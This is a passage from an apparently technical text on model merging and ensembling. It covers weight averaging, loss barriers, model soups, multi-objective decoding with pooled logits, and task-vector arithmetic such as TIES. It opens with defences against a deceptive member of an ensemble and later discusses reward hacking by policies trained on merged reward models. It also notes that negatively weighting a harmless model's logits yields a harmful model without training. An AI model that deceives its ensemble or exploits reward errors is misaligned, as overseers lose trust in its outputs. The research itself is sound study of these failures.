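Wolf and colleagues also tried defences that work without knowing which member is deceptive. One is based on the election of the Doge of Venice, which alternated lotteries with votes. It runs the aggregator on every non-empty subset of the last drafts and takes a majority vote of the results. This raised accuracy on the split passages from 44% to 61%. With three drafts there are seven subsets, and each draft appears in four of them, which may be why the vote recovered only part of the loss.

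A defence that needed less computation worked better. The software converts each draft into a vector that represents its meaning, sorts the vectors into two groups, and passes only the drafts in the larger group to the aggregator. Accuracy on the passages rose to 82%, and the AlpacaEval 2.0 score returned to 50.2%. When the aggregator instead received all the drafts, labelled by group, accuracy on the passages reached only 55%.

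Discarding the smaller group of drafts is a majority vote on meaning, and it depends on the honest members writing similar drafts. Sorting three different drafts into two groups always leaves one out, even when all three are honest. If two members share a mistake, as language models from different companies often do, the filter will discard the correct draft. Taking every draft from the best model avoids weak members, but if that model is the deceptive one, the filter has no drafts from an honest model to keep.

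## When does averaging weights act like averaging outputs?

A network made by averaging the components' weights takes no more compute to run than one component, while an ensemble has to run all of them. Sometimes the averaged network gives nearly the same answers as the ensemble, so the developer gets nearly the same accuracy with a fraction of the compute. But averaging the weights of two good networks can also produce a useless one.

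### The straight-line argument

Write f(x; θ) for the logits that a network with parameters θ gives for input x. Suppose that near some point θ₀ the logits are almost linear in the parameters:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀).

The gradient ∇f gives the rate at which the logits change with each parameter, and it is fixed once we have chosen x and θ₀. If every component θᵢ lies in this region and the weights wᵢ sum to one, then

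f(x; Σ wᵢθᵢ) ≈ Σ wᵢ [f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θᵢ − θ₀)] ≈ Σ wᵢ f(x; θᵢ).

The averaged network's logits are the average of the components' logits, so within this region weight averaging acts as a logarithmic pool, near-vetoes included.

The argument is exact for components that differ only in their final layer, like the first pair of refund models. Elsewhere in a network, weights in one layer multiply the results of weights in another. For example, if a logit is the product of two weights, a and b, components with weights (2, 3) and (3, 2) both give 6, while their average, (2.5, 2.5), gives 6.25. If we move the components twice as far apart around the same midpoint, to (1.5, 3.5) and (3.5, 1.5), they both give 5.25, and the error quadruples from 0.25 to 1.

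Wortsman and colleagues derive an exact formula for this gap. For two equally weighted components, the ensemble's logit minus the averaged network's logit is a weighted integral of the logit's second derivative along the line between the components. When that derivative is constant, the gap is one eighth of it. In the first example, the logit at a fraction t of the way along the line is (2 + t)(3 − t). Its second derivative is −2, so the gap is −0.25.

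### What curvature does to the loss

From the gap in logits, Wortsman and colleagues derive an approximate gap in loss, where the loss is the average of −ln of the probability given to the correct answer. For two components with weights 1 − α and α,

L(averaged) − L(ensemble) ≈ ½ α(1 − α) · [−d²L(averaged)/dα² + β² · E Var(Δf)].

Here Δf is the difference between the two components' logits for each option, and the variance is taken over the options, weighted by the averaged network's probabilities. E averages over inputs, and β scales all the logits to match the network's confidence to its accuracy. A positive result means the ensemble does better.

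The variance term always favours the ensemble, but it is small when the averaged network is confident. Suppose the components' logits differ by +2 for "pay" and −2 for "refuse", with equal weights and β at 1. If the averaged network gives each option 50%, the variance is 4 and the term adds 0.5 to its loss. If it gives "pay" 99%, the term adds only 0.02.

The other term favours the averaged network when the loss curves upwards along the line between the components. When the logits are exactly linear along that line, this curvature equals the variance term and the two cancel. The averaged network therefore has a lower loss than the ensemble only if the loss curves upwards more than it would with linear logits.

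Wortsman and colleagues tested the formula on 21 pairs of image classifiers at several values of α. It tracked the true difference in both loss and error rate, except for models fine-tuned at the highest learning rate (the size of each training step), which had moved far from their starting point. The derivation assumes nearly linear logits, so the formula is most reliable where the two methods differ least.

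### Two identical networks with a useless average

The function relu(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. A network with two hidden units can compute relu(x) − relu(−x), which equals x. Swapping the two units, along with the weights into and out of them, leaves the output unchanged.

| | Into unit 1 | Out of unit 1 | Into unit 2 | Out of unit 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | x |
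| Swapped network | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | x |
| Average of the weights | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An ensemble of these two networks would output x. Let x be the evidence that a receipt is genuine, let the output be the logit for paying, and fix the logit for refusing at 0. Both networks then tend to pay on convincing receipts and refuse on suspicious ones, with identical probabilities. The weight-averaged network pays half the time, whatever the receipt. The linear and logarithmic pools both preserve unanimity, but averaging weights does not preserve it here.

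This freedom to reorder hidden units is called permutation symmetry. Song and Zheng count (n!)^L equivalent arrangements for a network with L hidden layers of n units each, so a network with two layers of ten units has about 13 trillion. Nothing makes two networks that start from different random weights end up with the same arrangement.

Relu networks can also be rescaled without changing their output, for example by multiplying the weight into a unit by 10 and dividing the weight out of it by 10. But averaging the weight pairs (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) gives (5.5, 0.55), whose product is about 3, so the merged unit's output is about three times the output on which both networks agreed. A larger factor makes the error larger. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) uses this symmetry to prove that the loss between two solutions can be arbitrarily high. The proof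 constructs such pairs of solutions and does not show that ordinary training produces them.

### Loss barriers

Researchers check for this problem by measuring the loss at points along the straight line between two networks. At a fraction λ of the way from the original network to the swapped one, the output is (1 − 2λ)²x. It falls to x/4 at λ = 1/4 and to zero at the midpoint, then returns to x at the swapped network. The amount by which the loss rises between the two networks is called the loss barrier, and two networks with a barrier near zero have linear mode connectivity.

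Definitions of the barrier differ in what they subtract from the loss on the line. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (Ito, Yamada and colleagues, 2025) subtracts the average of the two components' losses, weighted by position on the line, while *BUMP* (2026) subtracts the plain average. If the components have losses of 0.2 and 0.6 and the loss rises linearly between them, the barrier is 0 by the first definition and 0.2 by the second. *BUMP* avoids this discrepancy by requiring components with roughly equal losses.

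A shared pretrained start usually keeps the barrier low. If a hidden unit in the reference model already responds to dates on receipts, fine-tuning two copies will adjust that unit in each, but is unlikely to make a different unit respond to dates instead. The copies' weights also stay close together. In Song and Zheng's bound, the loss at the midpoint exceeds the components' average loss by at most (C/8) · ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖², where C is the greatest curvature of the loss. Nobody knows C for a large language model, so the bound explains why closeness helps but doesn't guarantee a good merge.

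Two networks need to share more than their random starting weights for weight averaging to work. In a 2020 experiment described by Wortsman and colleagues, Frankle and colleagues trained pairs of networks on ImageNet from the same random weights, changing only the order of the data. Interpolating between the weights of a trained pair gave networks that did no better than chance. When the pair also shared the early part of training, accuracy did not drop. The same year, Neyshabur and colleagues found that interpolating between two copies fine-tuned from one pretrained model did not reduce accuracy either.

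Aggressive fine-tuning can undo the advantage. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned 32 copies of the language model BERT-large to classify the sentiment of film reviews, using a wide range of learning rates. The best copy was right 92.2% of the time, but the model made by averaging the weights of all 32 was right 50.8% of the time, about as often as guessing.

### How far realignment helps

Before averaging independently trained networks, an engineer can try to undo the reordering. Weight matching does this by searching for the order of one network's units that brings its weights closest to the other's. In the relu example, it would swap the units back, and the average would then be perfect.

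The method is motivated by a conjecture, stated informally in *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching* (2024), that a suitable reordering will remove the barrier between almost any two sufficiently wide networks. The best-known evidence comes from *Git Re-Basin* (2022), which connected independently trained image classifiers in this way, though the networks had to be very wide. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, reordering failed until the researchers had widened one standard network 32-fold and another fourfold. *Git Re-Basin* also found no such connection early in training, so the reordering symmetry alone doesn't explain the connection.

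Most of this evidence concerns pairs of networks. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) points out that a network may need one reordering to line up with a second network and a different one to line up with a third. Averaging well in pairs therefore doesn't guarantee a good average of three or more.

Ito and colleagues found that independently trained classifiers can be averaged without reordering when they are very wide. At 16 and 32 times the usual width, averaging without reordering lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 1.3 and 2.7 percentage points for two types of network, compared with 7.0 and 5.1 points after weight matching. These are averages over only three merges, and the experiments used small datasets.

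Their explanation also shows what kind of pool results. In a wide network trained with enough weight decay (a penalty on large weights), each layer responds to relatively few patterns. One network's weights then barely respond to the other's features. At the second layer, the product of the averaged weights and the averaged features has four terms:

½(W₁ + W₂) · ½(z₁ + z₂) = ¼(W₁z₁ + W₂z₂ + W₁z₂ + W₂z₁).

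The last two terms nearly vanish, leaving half of the average of the two networks' results. The same halving happens at each later layer, so with three layers the merged network's logits are a quarter of the ensemble's. If the ensemble had logits of 4 for "pay" and 0 for "refuse", it would choose "pay" 98% of the time, while the merged network, with logits of 1 and 0, would choose it 73% of the time. The two systems rank the options identically but differ in confidence, so the merged network matches the logarithmic pool only after the engineer scales its logits back up.

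### From one training run to many

Averaging weights is older than merging separate models. Statisticians studied averaging the parameters along a single optimisation run around 1990, and in 2018 Izmailov and colleagues applied the idea to neural networks as stochastic weight averaging. They averaged checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved at different points in one run, and found that the averaged network lay in a flatter part of the loss surface and performed better on new data.

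Wortsman and colleagues extended this in 2022 to separate fine-tuning runs and called the averages model soups. The plain average of their 72 copies of CLIP classified 79.97% of ImageNet images correctly, slightly below the best single copy. On unfamiliar kinds of images it scored 51.45%, above both the best copy and the ensemble of all 72.

Their preferred method, the greedy soup, sorts the copies by accuracy on held-out data, then adds each one only if the average does not get worse. It kept 5 of the 72 copies and scored 81.03% on ImageNet, close to the full ensemble's 81.19%. In a larger experiment with ViT-G, the greedy soup kept 14 of 58 copies and reached 90.94%, just above the previous record of 90.88% and a record for 2022. A greedy ensemble scored 90.93%. A soup can match an ensemble's accuracy with one network, though here the selection rule had already removed most of the candidates,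 including any that made the average less accurate.

A merged network can match an ensemble's accuracy without matching its probabilities. Wortsman and colleagues found that ensembling made the classifiers' confidence more reliable, but averaging their weights did not substantially improve it. A developer who uses the merged network's probabilities, for instance to decide which refund requests to send to a human, can't assume that they equal the ensemble's.

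### What laboratories average now

In current language-model training, most weight averaging takes place within a single run. *WSM* (2025) treats this averaging as a substitute for learning-rate decay, the usual practice of taking smaller and smaller steps at the end of training. If training moves from θ₀ by a step g₁ and then by a step g₂, the average of the three checkpoints is θ₀ + ⅔g₁ + ⅓g₂. This is where training would have ended if the first step had been ⅔ as large and the second ⅓ as large. The match is only approximate in practice, because smaller early steps would have changed the direction of the later ones.

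NVIDIA merged checkpoints to monitor the training of a language model on 25 trillion tokens. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that, while the learning rate was constant, merged checkpoints scored 2 to 4 points higher than unmerged ones on the average of 12 benchmarks. The engineers could therefore estimate the model's final quality without separate decay runs, which might have used 16% of the pretraining computation. The figures somewhat overstate the benefit of merging, since at each point the engineers reported the best of three merges on the same benchmarks. Once the learning rate began to fall, the advantage shrank until merged and unmerged checkpoints scored nearly the same. Even so, the base model NVIDIA chose was a merge of checkpoints from a 500-billion-token window.

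For its larger successor, NVIDIA tried many merges, with windows from 125 billion to a trillion tokens. According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA chose one that balanced knowledge, mathematics and code. Choosing a merge this way depends on which abilities the engineers prioritize.

Other developers use much narrower windows. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes averaging the last six checkpoints, spread over about 8 billion tokens, with more weight on the recent ones. The average included the weights of the model's expert router and outperformed every checkpoint in the window. *Extra-Merge* (2026) instead found that weighting the checkpoints equally gave the lowest and steadiest loss. Merging does not always help. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports trying several merges at the end of training, finding no consistent improvement,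 and keeping an unmerged checkpoint. Image generators have long used a running average of their weights, which *Nucleus-Image* (2026) notes is also a weighted average of past checkpoints.

A few developers also average separate runs. *Olmo 3* (2025) ran midtraining, a stage that follows the main pretraining and uses more selective data, twice with different random seeds for its 32-billion-parameter version. On mathematics, the averaged model scored 2.9 points higher than the first run and 1.6 higher than the second, and it became the final midtrained model. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) repeated the procedure with two runs on different subsets of one data mixture. *Trajectory Soup* (2026) averages both within and across runs, taking several checkpoints from each.

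All these components pursue the same training objective, so they resemble the shop's five copies trained to recognise genuine receipts more than its customer-keeper and cost-cutter. Checkpoints from one run are even more alike. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) describes their updates as strongly correlated and reports that plain averaging worked better on them than two methods designed to reconcile conflicting fine-tunes. The success of averaging in these laboratories is good evidence that it smooths out training noise, but almost none about how it affects components trained on different rewards.

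### A compromise that needs checking

A weight average minimises the total squared distance to its components' parameters, whereas the logarithmic pool minimises a weighted KL divergence to its components. In *On Defining Neural Averaging*, Lee and Ngo (2025) show that gradient descent on this squared distance produces a model soup in one pass through the components. They contrast the soup with drawing one component at random for each prediction, since that component may have learned nothing relevant to the input. They also expect the plain mean to work poorly when the components lie in separate regions of the loss surface, and propose more adaptive ways of combining them.

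Distance in parameters is a poor measure of disagreement, since the two relu networks are far apart in parameters but behave identically. An ensemble's answer depends only on its members' outputs, so replacing a member with another that behaves identically changes nothing. The same replacement in a weight average can ruin the result, because the average also depends on the order and scale of the hidden units, which no test of the components' behaviour reveals. We can therefore call the average of two policies a compromise without inspecting either network's weights, but whether the average of two sets of weights is a compromise depends on how the merged network behaves.

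Before discarding the components, a developer can check this by running them and the merged network on the same inputs and comparing the merged network's logits with the components' average logits. A low loss barrier is weaker evidence. Suppose both refund models and the merged network answer every test case correctly, and the two models disagree only about torn coats without receipts, which the test set omits. The merged network's test loss is then low whether its answers about those coats match one model's or neither's. The logit comparison therefore has to include the inputs on which the components disagree.

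## Does merging fine-tunes maximise the sum of their rewards?

Suppose a developer fine-tunes one copy of the refund model with a reward for keeping customers and another with a reward for cutting costs, and wants a single model that serves both aims. Under certain conditions, averaging the two models' logits gives exactly the best policy for the average of the two rewards. Averaging their weights only approximates that policy, and sometimes the approximation is poor.

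### Multiplying policies adds their rewards

With a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy for a reward Rᵢ is proportional to π₀(x) · exp(Rᵢ(x)/β), where π₀ is the reference model. The logarithmic pool raises each such policy to the power of its weight wᵢ and multiplies the results:

Π πᵢ(x)^wᵢ ∝ π₀(x)^(Σ wᵢ) · exp(Σ wᵢRᵢ(x)/β).

The weights sum to one, so the reference model appears once, and the right-hand side is the best policy for the reward Σ wᵢRᵢ under the same penalty. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* and use it as the basis for multi-objective decoding, which combines the logits of several fine-tuned models during generation. The pool follows a utilitarian rule (the weighted sum in Harsanyi's theorem), with each model's training reward as its utility. A user can change the balance between rewards by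 changing the weights, without training a new model.

In the table, the reference model gives all three options the same probability and the two models have equal weights.

| | Pay | Voucher | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for keeping customers | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Reward for cutting costs | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Average reward | 2 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Pooled policy, β = 1 for both models | 31% | 51% | 19% |
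| Pooled policy, β = 0.25 for the cost-cutter | 1% | 37% | 62% |

In the last row the penalties differ, so the pool is proportional to π₀(x) · exp(Σ (wᵢ/βᵢ)Rᵢ(x)), and each reward counts in proportion to wᵢ/βᵢ. The developer has set the weights at 50–50, but the cost-cutter's reward has four times as much influence, and refusal overtakes the voucher. Multiplying that reward by 4 and leaving the cost-cutter's penalty at 1 would have the same effect. The developer therefore can't tell how much influence equal weights give each model without knowing the scale of each reward and the strength of each penalty. A developer who knows the penalties can correct for them by choosing each wᵢ in proportion to βᵢ times the intended weight.

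Weights can be negative, as long as they sum to one. Shi and colleagues gave a weight of 5 to a model trained for better answers and −4 to one trained for safer answers. The pool's harmlessness score fell to −14.88, from −8.26 for the first model alone. Anyone who can read the logits of both models can therefore make a harmful model without training it.

All this depends on the KL penalty. Suppose two models are trained without one, so that the first always pays and the second always refuses. The best compromise might be a voucher or an exchange, but neither model ever offers either, and their policies would look the same whichever was better. Shi and colleagues prove that no method of combining such policies can work in every case. The KL penalty keeps some probability on each model's second and third choices, and those probabilities contain the information about compromises. If the developers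 reverse the order of the KL divergence in the penalty, the decoding rule becomes a weighted harmonic mean of the models' probabilities.

### Conditions for the exact result

The derivation applies to whole replies, but a language model can't score every possible reply before it starts writing. Multi-objective decoding therefore combines the models' next-token probabilities and takes the token with the highest combined score. Suppose two models each open half of their replies with "We" and half with "Please". After "We", one model's replies offer payment 99% of the time and the other's refuse it 99% of the time. After "Please", both models' replies always refer the customer to a manager. Pooling token by token gives the two openings equal probability. Pooling whole replies gives "Please" a probability of 83%, because every reply that begins with "We" is very unlikely under one of the models.

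*Merge and Guide* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives formulas that explain the difference. An optimally fine-tuned model's probability for a token includes a forecast of the reward that will follow, and the forecast assumes that the same model will write the rest. When two models favour different continuations, the sum of their forecasts is higher than the reward the pool can achieve. The same error occurred in the drone example, where the ensemble took off without an agreed destination.

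The models must also have reached the best policy for their rewards. Shi and colleagues prove that if the models haven't, the pool falls short of the best achievable value by at most 2e^C · L, in units of β. Here L is the largest error in any response's log-probability, and C is an upper bound on how far the models are from the reference model. This bound can be large for long responses. An error of 0.05 per token adds up to 10 over 200 tokens, which makes the bound at least 20.

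Finally, the models need a common reference. Without one, the pool still maximises the summed rewards minus a penalty, but the penalty is for diverging from the logarithmic pool of the different references, which may not be a model anyone wants. In practice, the method runs on any models that share a vocabulary. Shi and colleagues combined a code model with 7 billion parameters and two general models with 13 billion. With equal weights, the combination scored 22.0 on a coding test, where the three models alone scored 41.7, 26.2 and 27.4. On a reasoning test it scored 55.7, while none of the three exceeded 49.4. Raising the code model's weight to 0.75 lifted the coding score to 45.1. The theory predicts none of these three results, all of which fall outside the range of the individual models' scores.

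### Rewarded soups

Running every model for every token takes a lot of compute. Averaging the weights avoids this, and it has the same effect as pooling the models' outputs where the logits are nearly linear in the parameters, because the average then acts as a logarithmic pool. In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) proposed fine-tuning one copy of a model on each reward and averaging the copies with coefficients λᵢ chosen afterwards to suit the user. They state two working hypotheses.

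The first is that, for every reward Rₖ,

Rₖ(Σ λᵢθᵢ) ≥ Σ λᵢRₖ(θᵢ).

The right-hand side is the expected reward from picking one copy at random for each request, so the hypothesis is that the soup does at least as well as random dictatorship on every reward. The second, stronger hypothesis is that the soups cover the whole Pareto front, the set of trade-offs in which no reward can rise unless another falls. If so, some soup is optimal for any given weighted sum of the rewards, though its coefficients may differ from the user's weights.

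Rame and colleagues prove a version of this for quadratic rewards. Suppose each reward falls away from its peak θᵢ as ηᵢ‖θ − θᵢ‖², and the user gives it a weight of μᵢ. Setting the gradient of the weighted sum to zero gives

θ* = Σ μᵢηᵢθᵢ / Σ μᵢηᵢ.

This is a weighted average of the copies, with coefficients proportional to μᵢηᵢ, so some soup is optimal. If one reward peaks at 0, the other peaks at 1 and is four times as steep, and the user weights them equally, the best soup is at 0.8 and the plain average is at 0.5.

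The scale of rewards has a different effect in the proof than in the KL formula. Multiplying a quadratic reward by 4 doesn't move its peak, so the fine-tuned copy and the plain average stay the same, even though the best compromise moves. Under a KL penalty, the same change makes the copy's policy more extreme and moves the average towards it. Real fine-tuning may fall between the two cases. Either way, a developer can't tell from the soup's coefficients how much weight each reward effectively gets.

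When the steepness of each reward also varies by direction, the best compromise may lie off the line between the copies. Rame and colleagues bound how far the best soup can fall short of the optimum for two rewards. Suppose the user weights the rewards equally, and each copy would lose the same amount of its own reward by moving to the other's position. If the rewards' steepness differs by a factor of at most 4 in every direction, the shortfall is at most 9% of that amount. The shortfall stays below 25% of that amount however large the factor is.

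The experiments covered text, images and a simulated walking robot. In the main language test, two copies of LLaMA-7B summarised news articles, one trained with a reward model for completeness and the other with one for factual accuracy. The soups' rewards lay above the straight line between the two copies, as the first hypothesis requires. To test the second, the researchers compared the soups, which needed only two training runs, with a series of models trained directly on weighted sums of the rewards. The results were roughly equal. On a measure of the distance from an ideal trade-off, where lower is better, the soups scored 0.367 and the directly trained models 0.340. On Reddit posts, the soups did slightly better, scoring 1.176 against 1.186.

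Soups did best when the rewards were similar. For two measures of how attractive an image is, they beat training directly on the sum. Adding a reward that tended to fall as image quality rose made the soups worse, and Rame and colleagues expect poor results when rewards are completely opposed. The method is therefore least reliable for the customer-keeper and the cost-cutter, whose conflict gives the developer the most reason to want a compromise. In an image-captioning test, combining the copies' outputs did better than averaging their weights, but took twice as much computation to run.

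### A sum that no weight average can reach

Shi and colleagues gave a counterexample to the second hypothesis. A network chooses among three outputs, and each of three rewards gives 1 to a different output and 0 to the others. The reference model is uniform and β is 1, so the best policy for each reward has a logit of 1 for its own output and 0 elsewhere. Each fine-tuned copy produces its logit of 1 by multiplying a weight of 1 in the first layer by a weight of 1 in the second. Averaging the copies scales both weights by λᵢ, so the merged logits are λ₁², λ₂² and λ₃².

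If the user weights the rewards at 0, ⅓ and ⅔, the best policy has logits of t, t + ⅓ and t + ⅔ for some constant t. To match them, an average would need coefficients of √t, √(t + ⅓) and √(t + ⅔), which sum to at least 1.39, but its coefficients must sum to 1. The logarithmic pool gives the right logits directly.

In this example, weight averaging falls only slightly short of the best policy. The best policy gives the three outputs 23%, 32% and 45%, and the soup with coefficients of 0, ⅓ and ⅔ gives them 27%, 30% and 42%. Letting the coefficients sum to 1.39 instead of 1 would make it possible to match the best policy exactly. The example disproves the claim that some weight average is always optimal, but it doesn't show that the loss is usually large.

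Shi and colleagues trained three copies of Llama 2 7B, one each to be helpful, harmless and humorous, and scored them with three reward models. They report that combining the models' outputs beat merging their parameters by 12.8% in overall reward, with the three objectives weighted equally. The table gives the scores behind that figure, with averages calculated for the single models and for picking one of them at random.

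| | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Humour | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful model | 1.91 | −1.15 | −0.44 | 0.11 |
| Harmless model | −0.83 | 1.62 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Humorous model | −0.11 | 0.45 | 1.64 | 0.66 |
| One model drawn by lot | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Outputs combined | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Weights averaged | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.39 |

The 12.8% is how much higher 0.44 is than 0.39. This percentage is arbitrary because reward scores have no natural zero. Adding 1 to every score would cut it to 3.6%. Combining outputs scored higher than averaging model weights at seven of the ten mixed weightings tested. Averaging scored higher at the other three, all of which gave helpfulness a weight of at least 0.4.

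The humorous model and the harmless model each scored higher on their own than both pools on the equally weighted sum. The averaged weights also did worse than a random draw on harmlessness and humour, contrary to the first hypothesis of rewarded soups. For combined outputs, the result need not contradict the theory, which predicts that the pool maximises the summed reward minus the KL penalty, because the humorous model may have moved much further from the reference. But the researchers could not measure that distance, because their method always takes the top token and so defines no probabilities over replies. The experiment shows a modest advantage for combining outputs over averaging weights, but leaves open whether either method finds the best trade-off.

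In another test, the researchers stopped fine-tuning early so that no model was close to optimal for its reward. Combining the three models' outputs gave an average of 59.5 across five quality scores, higher than any of the models alone. Averaging their weights gave 57.8, lower than two of them.

### Training on mixtures first

Later work has tried to improve the models being merged. Xie and colleagues illustrate the problem with two quadratic rewards that depend on two parameters. The first peaks at (1, 1) and the second at (3, −1), and the second is four times as steep as the first in the vertical direction only. With the rewards weighted equally, the optimum is (2, −0.6), where the average reward is −2.60. The plain average of the peaks is (2, 0), which scores −3.50, and the best point on the line between the peaks scores −2.86.

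Their remedy, Bone Soup, trains each copy on a mixture of the rewards. In the example, one copy learns from a 60–40 mixture and the other from a 40–60 mixture. The average of the two copies is about (2, −0.58), which also scores −2.60 after rounding. Xie and colleagues consider two rewards that are each equally steep in every direction, with one steeper than the other. They prove that Bone Soup then beats averaging copies trained on single rewards over at least 71% of the range of user preferences, centred on an equal split. They also found training on mixtures more stable. A model trained mainly for factual accuracy ended up more accurate than one trained only for accuracy. The second model drifted faster from the reference, so its training had to stop sooner.

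The gain comes with less flexibility. The developer has to choose the mixtures before training, and a user whose preferences lie outside their range needs negative coefficients. With mixtures of 60–40 and 40–60, a user who wants 90–10 needs coefficients of 2.5 and −1.5, which put the merged model far outside the region between the copies, where averaging is safest.

*Merge and Guide* combines the two approaches. It merges the policies into one model and merges a second set of networks, which predict future reward, into another. It then uses the merged reward predictor to adjust the merged policy's token probabilities. This takes two networks however many rewards there are, whereas multi-objective decoding needs one for each reward.

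### Averaging during training

Developers can also average weights between rounds of training. WARP, a method from 2024, averages several policies, moves the result part of the way back towards the model they started from, and then resumes training. By the derivation for pooled rewards, if the logits are nearly linear in the weights, keeping a fraction λ of the change from the reference gives a policy proportional to π₀(x) · exp(λR(x)/β), which is the best policy for a penalty of β/λ. Going halfway back therefore doubles the penalty without retraining. Xie and colleagues sometimes move a merged model further from its starting point, which, by the same derivation, weakens the penalty.

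A related method, WARM, averages the weights of several reward models trained under different conditions, then trains one policy on the merged reward model. This is meant to make rewards more reliable on unfamiliar answers, so that the policy has fewer errors to exploit. The merged model approximates the plain average of the separate rewards and takes no more compute to run than one of them. *UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) reports that an ensemble of four reward models took about four times as long as a single one. But merging discards the disagreement between the reward models, so the developer can no longer use the minimum of their rewards or subtract the variance. Errors that all the reward models share also remain after merging, as they do in an ensemble.

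Fu and Xue compared their own method with WARM and ensembles on the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama. Their method copies parts of a fine-tuned language model to make eight experts, trains these together as a reward model on human preferences, and then merges them back into an ordinary network. They used a larger reward model's scores as the measure of the true quality of the policies' answers. With four or six routed experts active during training, their method generally produced better policies than WARM or the ensembles.

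This is weak evidence against WARM. The researchers were testing a rival method on a small model, and they merged only three reward models for WARM. Their larger judge was also trained on the same preference data, so it may share the errors it was supposed to detect. Still, their results suggest that merging reward models delays reward hacking more than it prevents it. With six active experts, the policy trained on the merged reward model reached a higher peak in true quality and then declined, while the policy trained on the unmerged experts generally kept improving until training ended.

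## What decides the result when fine-tuned updates conflict?

Suppose a parameter is 0.1 above its reference-model value in one fine-tuned refund model and 0.5 below it in another. Averaging the weights puts the merged parameter 0.2 below the reference value. Some newer merging methods instead keep only the larger change, some choose between the changes at random, and some give more weight to the model whose outputs are more sensitive to the parameter. The software repeats this process for every parameter, and no single parameter stands for "pay" or "refuse".

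### Adding, scaling and negating task vectors

Most of these methods work on task vectors. A task vector τ is the list of changes that fine-tuning made to the reference model's parameters θ₀. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, add up several task vectors, multiply the sum by a scale λ, and add the result to the reference model:

θ = θ₀ + λ(τ₁ + … + τₙ).

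Setting λ to 1/n gives the plain average of the weights, while setting it to 1 applies every update at full strength. Where the logits are nearly linear in the parameters, adding two task vectors at full strength adds the models' rewards instead of averaging them.

Ilharco and colleagues chose λ using held-out data. They fine-tuned copies of the image model CLIP on eight tasks, such as reading traffic signs and classifying satellite photographs. Adding two task vectors gave a single model that kept 98.9% of the specialists' accuracy on average, and adding all eight gave one that kept 91.2%.

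Subtracting a task vector should remove a skill or a habit. The researchers fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracted the task vector from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, while perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments instead left 1.8% of outputs toxic. Training the model directly to make toxic comments less likely removed all toxic outputs but raised perplexity above ten billion. Subtracting a random vector of the same size changed neither measure.

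Task vectors can also form analogies. To improve a model's recognition of lion sketches without training on any, the researchers added the vectors for sketched dogs and real lions and subtracted the vector for real dogs. Across four such cases, accuracy rose by an average of 3.4 percentage points.

### When tasks do not disturb one another

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, state the condition under which this arithmetic works perfectly. Let each task t have its own set of inputs Dₜ, with no overlap between tasks, and let αₜ be the coefficient on its task vector. The network has weight disentanglement if

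f(x; θ₀ + Σ αₜτₜ) = f(x; θ₀ + αₜτₜ) for every x in Dₜ,

and if the network behaves like the reference model on inputs that belong to no task. Suppose model A learned only about coats and model B only about shoes. If the condition holds with both coefficients at 1, the merged model treats coats exactly as A does and shoes exactly as B does. Each component is then a dictator on its own inputs, as in a routed system, but without a router.

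The model trained to keep customers and the model trained to cut costs can't meet this condition, because both learned from the same refund requests and one network can't give two different answers to the same request.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measure how far a real network falls short by counting how often the merged model's prediction differs from that of a model with only the relevant task vector added. For CLIP, this error was small close to the reference model and grew once the coefficients exceeded 1. They also tested whether near-linearity explains the success of task arithmetic. When they replaced the smallest CLIP model with its linear approximation and added the same eight task vectors, average accuracy fell from 71.4% to 57.1%, so the arithmetic also relies on the network's nonlinear behaviour. Fine-tuning the linear approximation from the start raised average accuracy to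 76.5%.

The researchers found disentanglement in pretrained networks but not in randomly initialised ones, which does not explain what produces it. Ilharco and colleagues noticed that task vectors for different tasks are usually nearly orthogonal (cosine similarity near zero) and speculated that this prevents interference. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) traces disentanglement and orthogonal weight vectors to a common cause, and reports that encouraging orthogonality during fine-tuning improves merges.

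Orthogonal updates can still conflict on individual parameters. The updates (1, 1) and (5, −5) are orthogonal, but they push the second parameter in opposite directions.

### Counting votes on one parameter

Suppose three fine-tunes changed a parameter by +0.1, +0.1 and −0.5. Averaging the updates would lower the parameter by 0.1, but a majority vote on the sign would raise it, because two of the three updates are positive.

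TIES, which Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023) introduced in *TIES-Merging*, lowers it by 0.5. According to *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024), the method addresses two problems, the noise that builds up in parameters during fine-tuning and updates that point in opposite directions. It has four steps:

1. Trim each task vector by keeping its largest entries (20% by default) and resetting the others to zero.
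2. Elect a sign for each parameter by adding up the surviving entries. Here the total is −0.3, so the elected sign is minus.
3. Average only the entries with the elected sign, ignoring zeros. Here that leaves −0.5.
4. Multiply the merged vector by λ and add it to the reference model.

The election is a majority vote weighted by the size of each component's update. With two components, the larger update wins every conflict, a rule that *SimMerge* (2026) states explicitly. Because the merged update excludes the losing updates, a small change can reverse the result. If the two positive updates were each 0.26 instead of 0.1, the total would be 0.02 and the merged update would jump from −0.5 to +0.26, while the mean would move only from −0.1 to 0.007.

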